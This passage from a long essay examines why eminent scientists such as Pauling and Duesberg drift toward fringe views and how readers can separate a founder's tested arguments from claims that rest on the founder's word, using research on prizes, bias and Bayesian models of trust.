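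The largest study of researchers who change subject is by Ryan Hill and colleagues and came out in *Nature* in 2025. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, it covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. To measure how far a researcher had moved, the team compared the journals that a new paper cited with the journals that the same person's papers had cited over the previous three years. Each set of citations becomes a list of numbers, one for each journal, and the size of the pivot is

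pivot = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

where **a** is the list for the new paper and **b** the list for the earlier ones. The score is 0 if the mixture of journals has not changed and 1 if the two lists have no journal in common. If someone used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally, the pivot is 0.5.

Hill's team counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5 per cent by citations for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. According to Academica's summary, the penalty appeared across fields and career stages and has grown over time.

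That comparison is between different people, and perhaps the researchers who move furthest were already struggling. The fall was much smaller when the team compared papers by the same researcher, so a good part of the gap probably reflects who moves. But moving itself also seems to do some harm. Hill's team followed researchers who had cited a paper that a journal later retracted. After the retraction, these researchers moved further from their old subjects than people who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and their hit rate fell. Because they had not chosen when to move, it is harder to blame the fall on careers already in trouble.

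Citations are a poor measure of whether a paper is right, because a newcomer's correct paper may go unread in the new field and a notorious paper may be cited by people refuting it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) suggests that connections account for part of the penalty for changing fields. Doctoral applicants who wanted to change discipline were at a disadvantage before they had any reputation to lose, and a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of it. The admissions committees had some reason for doubt, since those who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate. Contrary to the romantic view of outsiders, they were also no more likely than others to produce exceptional work.

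Changing subject is not a sign that a scientist is failing. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists switch topics less than their peers in the first dozen years of their careers, but switch more later. Staying with the same subject can also have drawbacks. In machine learning, after neural networks with many layers took over the field around 2013, researchers who kept to their earlier subjects published more papers but had less influence, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025).

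Working outside one's field is a reasonable explanation for ordinary mistakes, such as Pauling's trust in a comparison with old hospital files. It explains less convincingly why he still held his view after three negative trials. Thousands of researchers change field without becoming cranks, presumably because they listen when people in the new field point out a mistake. It also can't explain the errors of Duesberg and Fisher, who were using what they knew best.

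### Freedom after a prize

A famous prize makes it much easier to change subject, because the winner no longer has to impress anybody. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) tested what winners do with this freedom by studying the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics. The International Mathematical Union awards it every four years, and only to people under 40, so some outstanding mathematicians miss it because of when they were born. Oded Schramm, for instance, was born about three weeks too early to be eligible in 2002, and his New York Times obituary said he would otherwise almost certainly have won.

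Borjas and Doran compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders who had won other major prizes and whose early work was also very highly cited. In their twenties and thirties, both groups published about 3.4 papers a year. After the medal, the winners' output fell by about 24 per cent relative to the contenders'. Regression to the mean should not produce this difference, because both groups had been similarly successful beforehand.

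Borjas and Doran defined each mathematician's "comfort zone" as the two fields in which that person had published most, plus up to fifteen closely related fields for each, out of 73. Before the medal year, about 5 per cent of papers by both medallists and contenders fell outside this zone. Afterwards, the share rose to 10 per cent for the contenders and 25 per cent for the medallists, some of whom wrote about biology or economics.

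Medallists' moves into unfamiliar fields account for about half of the fall in their output. At the time of the award, a medallist was publishing about four papers a year. The medal raised the share in unfamiliar fields by about 15 percentage points, or about 0.6 papers a year, and each of these took about 0.2 years longer to prepare. The extra preparation took 0.12 of a year, enough to cut output by about 12 per cent. Stanislav Smirnov, a 2010 medallist, thought the slower pace might be worth it, because the prestige lets winners attempt high-risk projects. On average, though, medallists' chance of an exceptionally cited year fell by 15.6 percentage points relative to the contenders.

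For Nobel laureates the evidence is more mixed. In *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients*, Nepomuceno, Bayer and Ioannidis (2023) compared papers from the three years up to and including the prize with papers from the second to fourth years after it, counting citations over equal periods. The median laureate had 80.5 fewer citations for the later papers, and 45 of the 72 laureates saw a fall. The study had no control group, and Nepomuceno and colleagues don't claim to know the reason for the fall. The possibilities they list include less popular topics, riskier studies, a real loss of ability and regression to the mean. This was hardly a general collapse, since the laureates whose work drew the most citations before the prize generally still drew the most after it (correlation 0.93).

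Li and colleagues found that the average impact of laureates' papers dipped only temporarily. It was 11.1 per cent lower in the year after the prize than in the year before, but it had recovered by the fourth year, and the number of papers did not change significantly. The likelihood that laureates took up a topic they had never published on was 14.2 per cent, against 1.8 per cent expected by chance. The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn, for example, had worked almost entirely on one class of molecules until he won in 1987, then spent much of the next decade on self-assembly, which was new to him. These new topics tended to be less popular, which by itself could lower citations for a while. Li and colleagues note that the change of topic and the dip may not be causally related.

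*Resting on Their Laureates?* (Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues, 2023) found a longer decline. It compared 140 winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine with winners of the Lasker Award, a prestigious but less famous prize for medical research, matched by field and age. In the decade before their prize, the Nobel winners published about one paper a year more than the Lasker winners. Ten years after it, they published about one a year fewer, and their large advantage in citations had gone. This may be compatible with the finding of Li and colleagues, who compared laureates in all the sciences with their own earlier selves over a few years. The Lasker winners are an imperfect control group, because more than half of those who win the Lasker for basic research go on to win a Nobel, so many of them still had that prize to work towards.

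Bhattacharya and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the newest biomedical term in each paper's title and abstract and checking how long it had been in use. Before the prize, the Nobel winners used ideas one to three years newer than those in the Lasker winners' papers, but afterward they used older ones. This counts against the view that a Nobel Prize makes scientists pursue every new idea. Laureates seem to take up subjects that are new to them but that other scientists have often already studied.

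These researchers counted papers, citations, topics and terms, not fringe claims, and there is nothing wrong with a mathematician taking up biology. A grant committee would probably have stopped some of the odder projects if the founder had still needed its money. But freedom after the prize can't explain views that predate it, like Josephson's interest in consciousness. Nikolaas Tinbergen, who won for his work on animal behaviour, was already promoting unsupported treatments for autism in his Nobel lecture.

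### Intelligence and self-deception

Many people find drift puzzling because they expect intelligence to protect against it. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) found a correlation of 0.54 between general intelligence and the ability that several tests of rationality have in common, so the two share about 29% of their variation. That overlap now makes Lilienfeld and colleagues' answer to the puzzle look too strong as a general claim. They say that intelligence and rationality are "largely independent", and that general intelligence has little or no correlation with most cognitive biases.

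A 2008 paper by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, one of those behind the claim of independence, also has a weak replication record. FORRT's replication database entry, *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability*, lists one attempt, which failed. This is limited evidence, because the project that made the attempt tested only one result from each paper.

The bias that matters most here is *myside bias*, the habit of seeking and weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A founder who dismisses every negative trial is showing this bias. Stanovich et al. (2013) reviewed a range of experiments and concluded that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence. So a brilliant chemist may be better than most people at avoiding elementary errors with probabilities, but no better at giving up a favourite theory.

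Intelligent people may also be slightly worse at noticing this about themselves. Some studies have found that the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see biases in other people but not in oneself, is a little larger in people who do better on cognitive tests. Popular accounts often exaggerate this into a claim that clever people are more biased. A comment on the forum LessWrong, under *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out that the main paper on the subject said nearly the opposite, that most biases are weaker in people of higher ability, with the blind spot an exception.

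A bolder idea is that intelligence makes self-deception worse. *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning backwards from a conclusion one wants to reach, and someone with a quick mind should be better at finding arguments for that conclusion. Lilienfeld and colleagues quote Michael Shermer's remark that intelligence makes people "skilled at defending beliefs arrived at for non-smart reasons". The best-known support comes from an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people a small table of results from a supposed study of gun control and asked whether the policy had reduced crime. People who were good with numbers read the table more accurately than others when the right answer suited their politics, but not when it didn't.

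That result has not held up well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans, twice the original number, and on five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side, which is clear evidence of motivated reasoning. But skill with numbers helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome. Stagnaro and colleagues also list earlier replication attempts by other teams: one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also reports that people who were better with numbers were less biased overall, and that their skill did not make their prior attitudes more influential.

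These experiments aren't much like a scientific career. Reading a table in an online survey takes about a minute, whereas Pauling had years to think of reasons why the Mayo Clinic's trials did not count. His suggestion that earlier chemotherapy had spoiled the result was clever, and a less able man might not have thought of it. Great ability may help people defend a bad theory for decades, but nobody seems to have tested this, and the evidence people usually cite for it is poor.

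### Personality

The traits that help someone found a field may also lead to fringe views later. Lilienfeld and colleagues consider two candidates, openness to experience and narcissism. Openness, which covers curiosity, imagination and a taste for novelty, is higher in scientists than in other people and higher still in creative scientists. At extreme levels, it is associated with peculiar and irrational thinking. Narcissism is associated with a larger bias blind spot and less intellectual humility. Creative scientists tend to be confident, dominant and ambitious, traits that overlap with narcissism but are not identical to it.

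They admit that applying this to laureates is "conjectural", because they know of no systematic evidence that laureates are more narcissistic than other scientists or than people in general. The argument about openness has a similar gap. Creativity may correlate with openness, and openness with odd beliefs, without creativity correlating with odd beliefs. If the first two correlations were both 0.3, the third could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. Somebody would have to measure creativity and odd beliefs in the same scientists.

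Lilienfeld and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory that clever people behave foolishly because of errors such as a sense of omniscience and a sense of invulnerability. This describes some of the laureates rather well. But unless someone can detect the sense of omniscience before the foolish behaviour starts, the theory only redescribes the behaviour and doesn't explain it.

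Still, unlike the others, an account based on personality fits founders whose odd beliefs overlapped with their best work. If Wallace was simply a man who took to unusual ideas, some of which were right, we don't need a turning point to explain his spiritualism. This account would also mean that the early work came from the same unreliable source as the later claims. Other scientists have already tested the famous part of the early work, so this is a concern for whatever they left untested.

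### Admirers, reporters and money

Fame changes how other people treat a scientist. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe a "guru complex", in which followers accept whatever an eminent scientist says and the scientist comes to feel infallible. Reporters and conference organisers encourage this by asking for opinions on everything. The economist Paul Samuelson, himself a laureate, joked that Nobel winners turn into "pontificating windbags". Cédric Villani, who won the Fields Medal in 2010, blamed the drop in winners' productivity on being "so much invited and wanted by everybody".

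The evidence here is mostly anecdotal. Laureates clearly get more invitations, but it is much harder to show that the invitations damage their judgement, and no study has compared laureates who had many disciples with those who had few. Li and colleagues found mild evidence against the idea that winners retreat into a circle of admirers. After the prize, laureates wrote a larger share of their papers with co-authors. They did not gain new collaborators any faster than before, but the new ones were more established, and established researchers are presumably more willing than graduate students to disagree with a laureate.

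Financial motives are easier to document. Louis Ignarro shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in medicine for showing how nitric oxide relaxes blood vessels. A few years later he became a consultant to Herbalife, a food supplement company, and helped promote a product that supposedly boosts the body's nitric oxide. In 2004 he and his colleagues published a study in which mice given some of the product's ingredients developed fewer artery problems. As a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, he could publish it in the academy's journal without the usual peer review, and he did not disclose his contract. The journal later issued a correction. By 2012 Herbalife had paid him at least fifteen million dollars.

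Ignarro may have believed what he said about the supplement, which would make this a case of motivated reasoning with an unusually clear motive. If he didn't believe it, this wasn't drift, because drift has to be sincere. Either way, the payments are a good reason to distrust his endorsement but not his discovery, which earned the prize before Herbalife hired him.

### Age

There is almost no direct evidence on whether old age leads scientists to adopt fringe views, though people often blame it. Getting that evidence would require testing the same scientists' judgement over decades. *Biases in ecological research* (Zvereva and Kozlov, 2021) comes closest and reports a survey of 308 ecologists. On average, respondents thought their own studies were much less prone to bias than other people's, and this gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Senior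 scientists were also twice as likely to call the effect of bias on their own work negligible.

Ageing is only one possible reason. The younger scientists were twice as likely to have learned about bias at university, so the difference may come from training. Or people who doubt themselves may leave science while confident ones stay. Zvereva and Kozlov raise this possibility for women, who made up 57 per cent of the early-career group and 27 per cent of the senior one. The younger women were more critical of their own work than the men, but the senior women were not. A survey done at a single time can't show whether the senior women had become less self-critical or the more self-critical ones had left.

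Nepomuceno and colleagues found that laureates aged 42 to 57 lost a median of 660 citations after the prize, while those over 57 lost a median of 49, the opposite of what a theory of decline with age would predict. This is weak evidence too, because the younger group had only 17 people, and they may have had more citations to lose. Individual cases don't settle the question either. Montagnier was in his late seventies when he published his claims about diluted DNA, but Josephson was in his early thirties when he began his project on physics and consciousness.

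Some founders may have lost some of their judgement late in life, perhaps through illness. Their odd views are weak evidence of this, because younger people hold the same views. Better evidence would be independent of the disputed claim, such as new difficulty with technical work the founder used to find easy.

### From the cause to the early work

Usually more than one cause fits. Pauling had moved into an unfamiliar field, was famous, believed that vitamins had saved his own life, and was in his late sixties when he made his first public claims for them. A field can't determine precisely how much each cause contributed, but it often doesn't need to, because most of them have no bearing on the early work.

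Lifelong overconfidence is the main exception. Suppose a founder's old papers and letters contain many predictions made with 95 per cent confidence, and only 70 per cent of those that others have since checked came true. A reader who finds another unchecked prediction of this kind should give it an initial probability nearer 70 per cent than 95. The founder's early proofs and replicated experiments remain as credible as before. Readers can look for this problem in how the founder handled failed tests and criticism before becoming famous.

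If a founder drifts because of late decline, how far to trust their word depends almost entirely on when they gave it. An unchecked observation from before the decline keeps whatever credit it had, but later claims deserve much less, even in the field they founded. Someone who suspects decline but can't date it has no good basis for discounting the early work.

| Cause | Evidence that it leads to fringe views | What it implies for the early work |
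|---|---|---|
| **Fame and luck** | They make founders look worse, but don't produce fringe views | Nothing |
| **Distance from expertise** | Newcomers write fewer highly cited papers; nobody has counted fringe claims | Untouched; discount the founder's word in the new field |
| **Freedom after a prize** | Winners do change topics; some fringe views came first | Untouched, if the fringe view came after the prize |
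| **Motivated reasoning** | Real, but not clearly worse in intelligent people | Check untested claims in which the founder had a strong personal stake |
| **Lifelong overconfidence or extreme openness** | Conjecture, as far as laureates go | Tested results stand; trust early credences and untested claims less |
| **Flattery and media demand** | Mostly anecdotes | Work from before the fame is untouched |
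| **Money** | Clear payments in some cases | Work from before the payments is untouched; discount endorsements made after them |
| **Late decline** | Almost no direct evidence | The date is decisive: earlier work and testimony keep their weight, later testimony loses it |

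## Separating the argument from the founder's word

Most causes of a founder's drift toward fringe views don't affect tested results, but they do weaken whatever people accept on the founder's word. A claim usually depends on both testing and trust. Pauling's readers could check his arithmetic, but they had to take someone's word that the hospital's old files made a fair comparison.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about alignment, explained how argument and authority interact in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. If each only asserts something surprising about rocks, a listener will believe Barry and not Charles. But if each then gives an equally good, full technical case, and the listener understands both and confirms the references, Barry's fame should count for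 very little. Someone who already knows about Barry's fame, however, can still learn a lot from his argument.

In symbols, the rule is

P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument).

The left side is the probability of the claim given both the argument and this speaker's endorsement of the claim. The right side is the probability given the argument alone. Statisticians would call the claim and the endorsement *conditionally independent* given the argument.

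Yudkowsky gives the example of a sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90 per cent of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. If they then learn that the sprinkler is running, they should raise their estimate to 90 per cent. The fact that it is night no longer affects the estimate, because night made a slippery pavement more likely only by making it more likely that the sprinkler was on.

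Bayes' theorem shows when the rule holds for a founder:

P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument) × P(speaker | claim, argument) / P(speaker | argument).

The fraction at the end equals 1 if the founder was responding only to the argument, because the founder would have endorsed the claim just as readily if the same argument had supported something false. The endorsement then gives no further evidence that the claim is true. The rule therefore assumes that the founder had no other access to the truth. That assumption often fails, but it helps to start with the case where it holds.

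### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. A trusted founder then endorses it. The reader believes the founder is four times as likely to endorse such a claim if it is true as if it is false, so the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 makes them even, or 50 per cent. If the founder later takes up a fringe view and the reader cuts the ratio to 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 4, or 27 per cent.

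A second reader works through the argument and judges that evidence this good is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This reader gives the founder's word no weight, so the odds are 10 to 4, or 71 per cent, whatever the founder has done since.

| What the reader uses | Founder trusted | Founder discredited |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorsement only** | 50% | 27% |
| **Strong argument, checked (ratio 10)** | 71% | 71% |
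| **Weak argument, checked (ratio 1.2)** | 23% | 23% |
| **Strong argument multiplied by endorsement** | 91% | 79% |

The bottom row is a mistake if the argument was the founder's only reason, because it counts the same evidence twice. Admirers tend to forget the row above it. A reader who gave the claim a 50 per cent chance out of respect for the founder should drop to 23 per cent after finding the argument poor, even if the founder's reputation is spotless.

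The ratios of 4 and 1.5 may look arbitrary, but a simple model of trust can produce them. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, suppose that a source is either reliable or no better than a coin toss. If a reliable source always endorses true claims and never endorses false ones, and *r* is the probability that the source is reliable, the likelihood ratio of an endorsement works out as

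(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A ratio of 4 then means that the reader is 60 per cent sure the founder is reliable, and a ratio of 1.5 means 20 per cent. When *r* is zero, the ratio is 1 and the reader's confidence in the claim returns to 20 per cent, its level before the founder spoke, which is as low as losing trust can take it in this model.

The founder's endorsement should lower the reader's confidence below 20 per cent only if the founder endorses false claims more readily than true ones. If the founder endorsed 30 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones, for instance, the ratio would be 0.5 and the reader's confidence should fall to 11 per cent. Few people are that unreliable, so, as Klement argued, a belief's origin can rarely show that it is false. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007).

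A long list of errors can make a founder's judgment look worse than chance when it isn't. A founder who considers 100 fringe claims, five of them true, and randomly endorses a fifth of the true ones and a fifth of the false ones will endorse one true claim and 19 false ones. Although 95 per cent of the endorsed claims are false, the likelihood ratio is 1 because the founder endorses true and false claims at the same rate. The next fringe claim the founder endorses is probably false because most fringe claims are, and the endorsement doesn't make it any less likely to be true.

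### When the speaker still matters

Yudkowsky admits that nobody can eliminate reliance on authority. In the first comment under the essay, a reader objected that full technical cases, with an audience able to follow them, exist only in a few rare areas, and that published arguments are often a small fraction of what convinced the person making them. In other words, the founder usually has evidence that the published argument leaves out. This, or something like it, can make the rule fail in at least four ways.

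The simplest reason to give weight to a founder's word is *unshared data*. A founder who has run the same kind of experiment for thirty years has seen hundreds of results that never reached a journal, including some that count against the claim. If the founder still endorses the claim, that is some evidence beyond the published argument. A drift toward fringe views can destroy this evidence, because readers are relying on the founder to have weighed the unpublished results fairly.

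*Selected evidence* is worse, because it changes the strength of the visible argument. Suppose the ratio of 10 in the example came from a study that had a 50 per cent chance of a positive result if the claim was true and a 5 per cent chance if it was false. Suppose also that the founder ran ten such studies and published only the best one. At least one positive result was almost certain if the claim was true, but there was also a 40 per cent chance of one if it was false. The ratio is then about 2.5, and a reader who put the probability of the claim at 71 per cent should put it at 38 per cent. The published study looks the same whether the founder ran one study or ten, so a reader who has checked every line of it can still have good reason to ask whether the founder would have disclosed the other nine.

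Because of how arguments are selected, reading one for a claim can even leave a reader less confident in the claim than before. If a skilled advocate has spent years looking for support and offers only one weak argument, a reader may reasonably suspect that no better one exists. This reasoning also depends on knowing something about the advocate, since it would make no sense for someone who had mentioned the first argument that came to mind.

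Some arguments are too long to check. A reader who is 99 per cent sure of each step in a hundred-step argument should be only about 37 per cent sure that every step is right, if the possible mistakes are independent. Readers then fall back on the author's reputation for care. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky says his advice does not apply to global warming, because so many observations bear on it that someone who tries to check them all will do even worse than someone who tries to decide which authority to trust. Readers can also easily mistake being persuaded by an argument for having fully checked it. A much later commenter adds that popular cranks benefit from listeners who wrongly think they can follow the technical arguments.

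Finally, some premises are *judgement calls*. An experienced doctor may be right that two patients were at the same stage of an illness without being able to say exactly why. Yudkowsky accepts that a statement about probability theory deserves slightly more credence from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who spent decades on the subject, than the same statement from Yudkowsky. But when he found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, Jaynes's experience could not make the algebra correct.

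### Mathematics, where checking is cheapest

A mathematical proof comes closer than anything else to an argument that readers can inspect completely. It doesn't rely on unshared measurements, and its validity doesn't depend on how many failed proofs the author threw away. If the rule works anywhere, it should work for proofs, and three cases suggest that it does.

In 1916 the German mathematician Ludwig Bieberbach considered functions of the form f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … that never take the same value twice inside the unit disc. He conjectured that the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most n. He later became a committed Nazi, but this has no bearing on whether the conjecture is true. By the early 1980s mathematicians had proved the conjecture only up to n = 6. In 1984 Louis de Branges, of Purdue University, said he had proved it for every n.

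De Branges had previously announced proofs of other famous results that turned out to be wrong, and his new one was part of a book-length typescript, so few colleagues were keen to read it. He took it to Leningrad, where a seminar of specialists checked the argument over several weeks and confirmed it. Other mathematicians soon produced much shorter versions. His colleagues' initial reluctance was reasonable, since readers have limited time and a history of false alarms is a fair reason to read someone else's manuscript first. Once the seminar had confirmed the proof, however, his history was no longer a reason to doubt the theorem. Nor did this success lead mathematicians to accept the proof he later announced of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

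Michael Atiyah had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, and many colleagues considered him one of the greatest living mathematicians. In September 2018, aged 89, he presented a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a packed hall in Heidelberg. The written version was about five pages long and relied on a function he had introduced in another unpublished manuscript. Mathematicians who read it quickly concluded that it did not prove the hypothesis. Atiyah's reputation had brought the argument worldwide attention that an unknown author would never have received, but it could not make up for the missing steps.

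Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found a proof of the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read, but Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it with separate computer checks, as he explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

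Nobody had to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial interest in the result. People still had to trust the checking program and confirm that the statement it checked was the Riemann hypothesis. Checking both takes much less work than reading the proof, and people with no connection to the company can do it. A machine check removes the problem of the proof's length. It would not help with a claim about medicine, because the doubtful premises there are about patients.

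### Readers who can't check

A patient deciding whether to believe Duesberg cannot run the virology through Lean. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice in this position could choose between experts who disagree, and suggested five kinds of evidence:

- which expert argues better and deals with the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each
- how people qualified to assess experts rate them, including through credentials
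- what interests and biases each has
- how often each has been right before

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that novices cannot use these criteria where they most need them. A smooth debater may easily outshine a real expert. Opponents of a scientific consensus say it is only groupthink, and a novice can't tell whether they are right. Scientists properly depend on one another, and it takes expertise to know when they depend too much. People on both sides also have credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of those casting doubt on climate science, and opponents of COVID-19 vaccines cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Levy concludes that people mostly use the criteria to extend trust they already have, so those who trust universities trust the experts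 employed there, while others look elsewhere.

This seems right about disputes in which experts are divided, or in which a novice can't tell whether they are. It is less discouraging when a founder holds fringe views, because by definition nearly every relevant expert disagrees with those views. The patient only needs enough trust in medical researchers as a group to think that thousands of them are unlikely to have missed something this large, and doesn't have to rank Duesberg against one particular opponent. Levy would reply that a committed AIDS denialist lacks this trust, and that Goldman's list won't supply it. That is true of denialists, but most patients have some trust in medicine, and for them the second criterion settles the matter.

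Goldman holds that agreement among experts counts only so far as it is independent, a condition Levy also discusses. If ten experts independently endorsed a claim with a likelihood ratio of 4, the combined ratio would be 4¹⁰, or about a million. Ten disciples who would have agreed with anything the founder said add nothing to the founder's own ratio of 4. A reader who sees a list of a founder's eminent supporters should therefore ask how many had looked at the evidence before they heard the founder's opinion.

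### Founders outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack competence, and Pauling is his opening example. He counts someone as an expert if they have enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret it. Trespassers lack at least one of these.

On this definition, trespassing is much more common than the famous cases suggest, because many questions belong to several fields at once. Finding out what killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized". The cause of AIDS is surely such a question, since the evidence comes from epidemiology as well as virology. So Duesberg could trespass while still writing about retroviruses. He knew how they behave in cells, but the decisive evidence against him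 was about death rates in haemophiliacs.

A trespasser might offer three defences: nothing in the other field is relevant, their own evidence already settles the question, or their skills transfer. Ballantyne thinks people can seldom reasonably use any of them. The third is probably the most tempting for a scientist, and it is sometimes right, because skills can transfer when the same principle governs both tasks. In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys fired at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted better when the depth changed. But people who fail to transfer a skill often think they have succeeded, so a founder's confidence is a poor guide to whether their skills have transferred.

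Ballantyne's main advice is that experts who recognise they are trespassing should lower their confidence, but founders who have drifted rarely recognise it. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) asks for an account that explains what is wrong with trespassing even when the trespasser does not acknowledge it. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised, but that they must also know when to defer and to whom. This fits Pauling fairly well. He had the skills to read a clinical trial, but when three trials contradicted him, he accused the doctors who ran them of fraud and carelessness.

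The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never properly says who gets to draw the boundaries between fields, and that he ignores the benefits of outsiders' work. The second complaint is partly unfair, because Ballantyne thinks it is often fine to investigate a question in another field, and distinguishes this from holding a confident opinion about it. But the post is right that a rule against trespassing would be a bad way to judge arguments. A founder's endorsement is weaker evidence when the founder is trespassing, but if specialists in the other field have checked the argument and found it sound, it no longer matters that an outsider wrote it.

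### Attacks on the speaker

By the same reasoning, an ad hominem is fair only against the parts of an argument that depend on the arguer's credibility. A fully checked proof has no such parts, but when the founder is reporting observations that no one else made, an attack on credibility can damage nearly all of the argument. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied argumentation, was therefore a little too generous when he held that the proper use of an ad hominem is "to attack an arguer's credibility in order to criticise the argument she advocates".

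How much discrediting a source should weaken a claim also depends on what the listener already knows. Oaksford and Hahn give the example of an investor who is 50 per cent confident in a company. The owner recommends investing, and the investor, who trusts the owner almost completely, becomes 99.5 per cent confident. On learning that the owner is a sociopath, the investor decides the owner is only 50 per cent likely to be reliable, and confidence in the company falls to 75 per cent. A smoker, by contrast, is already 80 per cent sure that quitting would be good for them, and a doctor's advice to quit raises this to 99.9. If the smoker learns that the doctor smokes too, and loses the same amount of trust, confidence falls only to 92 per cent. Revelations about a founder should likewise have most effect on people who had little else to go on.

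People seem to reason roughly this way. Oaksford and Hahn gave 32 psychology students 16 short dialogues. In a typical one, the first speaker has heard somebody argue that Ford cars drive better, and the second replies that this person "doesn't know the first thing about cars". The students rated how convinced the first speaker should be after the reply, then how convinced that speaker had been before it. Average credence in the claim fell from 50 to 37 per cent, and from 71 to 52 per cent among speakers who had strongly believed it. Attacks on a person's character, circumstances or hypocrisy were about as effective as a control reply that involved no fallacy.

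The result counts against a rival theory that people treat ad hominems as breaches of the rules of discussion. Earlier experiments by Frans van Eemeren and colleagues had found that people rate such attacks as unreasonable, especially in scientific debates. But people can think an attack is unreasonable and still learn something from it. The later study was small, and the students never said what they would have believed before hearing any argument about the cars, so Oaksford and Hahn had to infer this prior belief from their model. The data fit the model well, but they can't directly show that belief falls only as far as the prior when people lose trust in a source. In the dialogues, the attacker also flatly asserted that Fords were no better, which may have lowered the ratings by itself.

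Harris, Hsu and Madsen, in *Because Hitler did it!* (2012), studied a more extreme ad hominem, the argument that something must be bad because Hitler did it. On a Bayesian account, its strength depends on how much more likely Hitler was to do a thing if it was bad than if it was good. Across three experiments, people's judgements were sensitive to the probabilities that matter on this account. Harris and his co-authors also used probabilities stated by the participants to calculate how convincing the argument should be, so the model could not be adjusted afterwards to make it fit.

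Later work points the same way. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem and a Bayesian congruent prior* (2015) describes a version of van Eemeren's experiment that measured changes in belief and found people extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant. Bhatai and Oaksford doubt that jurors can ignore a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris et al.) describes two experiments on appeals to authority, in which people's ratings also broadly matched a Bayesian model. So readers who think less of a founder's unsupported claims after an embarrassing revelation are not necessarily committing a fallacy. But all these studies used brief exchanges that gave the listener hardly any argument to inspect. They do not show that people stop caring about the speaker once they have a good argument to judge, which is the harder half of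 the rule.

### Listing the premises

Before deciding how much a founder's drift matters to a claim, a reader can go through the argument one premise at a time.

1. Write down the conclusion and every premise it needs, including the ones the founder left unstated.
2. Beside each premise, note who has checked it apart from the founder and the founder's followers.
3. If nobody has, decide whether a reader could check it from what is public. If so, check it or find someone who can.
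4. Mark the remaining premises as testimony, and write down whose testimony each one is. Judgement calls belong here, as do assurances that no contrary results are sitting in a drawer.
5. Apply the loss of trust only to premises that rest on the word of the person who lost it.

The fourth step can produce surprising results. Before the Mayo trials, a reader might have marked Cameron and Pauling's 1976 paper on vitamin C and cancer as follows.

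| Premise | What it rested on | Whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients lived about four times as long as controls, on average | Hospital records | Cameron's and Meuli's |
| The controls matched the treated patients in age, sex and type of cancer | The selection of old files | Meuli's |
| Survival in both groups ran from the same stage of illness | Clinical judgement and old notes | The hospital doctors' and Meuli's |
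| Nothing except vitamin C could explain the gap | Reasoning that any reader can assess | Nobody's |
| Starting earlier might add many more years of life | A guess | Cameron's and Pauling's |

Pauling was the famous author, but he had treated none of the patients and chosen none of the controls. His word mattered only for the last premise. The third and fourth premises were the weak ones, and a reader in 1976 could have doubted both while still thinking Pauling was the best chemist alive.

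## Using a founder's track record

Even careful readers usually have to take some of an argument's premises on the founder's word. The founder's *track record*, meaning all of their past checkable claims, right and wrong, is the natural evidence of how far to trust that word. In AI risk, the fullest dispute about a track record concerns Yudkowsky, who along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise the subject. His 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" treated human extinction from misaligned AI as virtually certain.

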